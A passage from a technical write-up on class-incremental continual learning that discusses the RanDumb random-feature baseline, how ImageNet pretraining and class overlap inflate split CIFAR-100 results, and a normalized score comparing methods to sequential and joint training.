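where $D$ is the number of features and the entries of $W$ and $b$ are random. With enough features, the similarity between two lists approximates a standard measure of similarity between the two images, the radial basis function kernel.

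RanDumb then keeps a running mean $\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. It assigns an image to the class with the smallest distance

$$(\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_k).$$

The covariance matters because many random features are strongly correlated, and without it the distance would count the same information repeatedly. Means and covariances are computed from sums, so neither the order of the images nor their division into tasks affects the result. The classifier processes one image at a time and stores none.

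It reached about 98% on MNIST, 56% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. On the standard online benchmarks that Prabhu and colleagues used, it beat networks that learned their features in a single pass. Since its score does not depend on the number or order of the tasks, it can serve as a reference for any class-incremental version of these datasets. Its 29% on CIFAR-100 is higher than the 24.7% that Li and colleagues report for ER-ACE in a single pass, even though ER-ACE stores images.

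The result suggests that a network trained online on a split dataset may learn features worse than random ones, but this does not hold in every set-up. OCM's 41.2% is well above RanDumb's score, so learned features can beat random ones in one pass with a good method and a large buffer. The generative classifier of van de Ven and colleagues reached 46.8% with many passes and pretrained convolutional layers. RanDumb mainly challenges methods that make one pass from random weights and store few images.

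RanDumb also illustrates the problem with measuring memory by the number of stored images. Its covariance matrix of 10,000 features has 100 million entries, which take 400 MB at 32 bits each, more than twice the size of the CIFAR-100 training set. RanDumb therefore shows that the learned features are poor, but not that someone short of memory could do without them.

### What pretraining changes

Joint training reaches only 49.8% on CIFAR-100 in the set-up of van de Ven and colleagues, even with convolutional layers pretrained on CIFAR-10. RanPAC scores 91.8% in the class-incremental test, 42 points higher, although it learned the classes in ten stages. It can beat joint training by this much only because it starts from a different network.

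Pretraining alone does not prevent forgetting. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay* includes a run with ordinary training of the layers on top of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. After ten tasks, it classified 90.6% of the images from the last task correctly and none from the other nine, for a final average of 9.1%. Sampling old features from stored prototypes raised the average to 36.9% with the same frozen network, so the gain came from the prototypes and not the pretraining.

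The comparison with other methods in the same paper is less informative. The paper's own method starts from the ImageNet network, whereas LwF, iCaRL and most other baselines start from random weights. SimpleCIL, which the paper describes as a method for pretrained models, is also listed with an untrained network, so its score of 5.2% is little evidence of how well it works. The fairest test would give SimpleCIL the same frozen features as the prototype method.

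The RanDumb paper reports that, with pretrained features and no stored images, training only a linear classifier beat most methods that fine-tune the network or learn prompts. RanPAC's strong results fit this finding, since it also relies on frozen features, with a random projection and class prototypes. A high score on split CIFAR-100 may therefore depend more on the quality of the frozen features than on the continual learning method that uses them.

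Pretraining may also have covered the classes in the test. ImageNet includes lions, tigers and castles, all of which are classes in CIFAR-100. When tigers appear in task seven, a network that learned to recognize them during pretraining only has to attach a new label to features it already has. This is not the same as training on the test set, because the CIFAR-100 test images are still new to the network, but it weakens the claim that the network learned its classes one task at a time.

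*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* uses a transformer whose pretraining left out 389 of the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes because they were similar or identical to classes in the test datasets. L2P scored 61.7% on ten-task CIFAR-100 with this transformer, about 21 points below the 82.9% that Li and colleagues report with a ViT-B/16. The transformer was also smaller and pretrained on fewer images, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from overlap. One could isolate the effect of overlap by comparing this transformer with an otherwise identical one whose pretraining left out 389 unrelated classes instead.

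The restricted network also changed the order of the methods. iCaRL, a 2016 method, reached 68.9% with it and beat L2P by seven points, though iCaRL had the advantage of stored images. Tables that compare iCaRL trained from scratch with a pretrained L2P usually show L2P far ahead, and these results suggest that much of that lead comes from the pretrained network. Van de Ven and colleagues avoided the overlap problem by pretraining on CIFAR-10, whose images and classes are similar to those of CIFAR-100 but do not overlap with them.

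### A normalized score

One way to reduce these differences is to report how far a method gets from plain sequential training towards joint training:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sequential}}{\text{joint} - \text{sequential}}.$$

A score of 0 means the method does no better than plain training, and 1 means it matches joint training. For experience replay on class-incremental split MNIST, the results of van de Ven and colleagues give

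$$\frac{88.79 - 19.89}{98.17 - 19.89} = 0.88,$$

and on split CIFAR-100 they give

$$\frac{37.57 - 7.71}{49.78 - 7.71} = 0.71.$$

The two accuracies are 51 points apart, but much of that gap exists because CIFAR-100 is harder for this network even when it trains on all the data at once. The table shows the same calculation for other methods from the same experiments.

| Method | Accuracy, split MNIST | Normalized | Accuracy, split CIFAR-100 | Normalized |
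|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 20.6 | 0.01 | 8.2 | 0.01 |
| LwF | 21.9 | 0.03 | 25.6 | 0.42 |
| Deep generative replay | 90.4 | 0.90 | 9.7 | 0.05 |
| Experience replay | 88.8 | 0.88 | 37.6 | 0.71 |
| Generative classifier | 93.8 | 0.94 | 46.8 | 0.93 |

The generative classifier's accuracy is 47 points lower on split CIFAR-100 than on split MNIST, but its normalized score is nearly the same because it handles staged learning about equally well on both. Deep generative replay, however, almost stops working on CIFAR-100, and its normalized score correctly reflects this failure of the method.

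The calculation does not correct for memory. Experience replay kept 1.7% of the training images on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-100, so its 0.71 on CIFAR-100 relied on a much larger share of the data. With equal shares, the gap between 0.88 and 0.71 would probably be wider.

The normalized score is also distorted if the reference runs are poorly trained. Calculated from the figures of Hsu and colleagues, EWC's normalized score on domain-incremental split MNIST is 0.08 if the sequential baseline uses Adam and −0.12 if it uses SGD, although EWC's accuracy is 58.9% in both cases. A fair comparison would try the same optimizers for EWC and the baseline and use the best result for each.

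A method's normalized score can also be above 1. In van de Ven and colleagues' experiments on split CIFAR-100 with the task label, brain-inspired replay, which generates internal features instead of images, reached 79.1% accuracy, and joint training reached 78.8%. This gives replay a normalized score of 1.02. For single-pass methods, the researcher has to decide whether joint training gets one pass or many. If it gets many, both slow learning and forgetting lower the score.

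Finally, classifiers with very different accuracies can have the same normalized score. On the transformer without the overlapping classes, joint training reached 82.8%. If plain sequential training scored 9% there, as it did on the ImageNet features in the prototype paper, L2P's 61.7% would give a normalized score of 0.71. Experience replay has the same normalized score in the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, but its accuracy is 37.6%. Someone choosing a classifier would need the accuracy as well.
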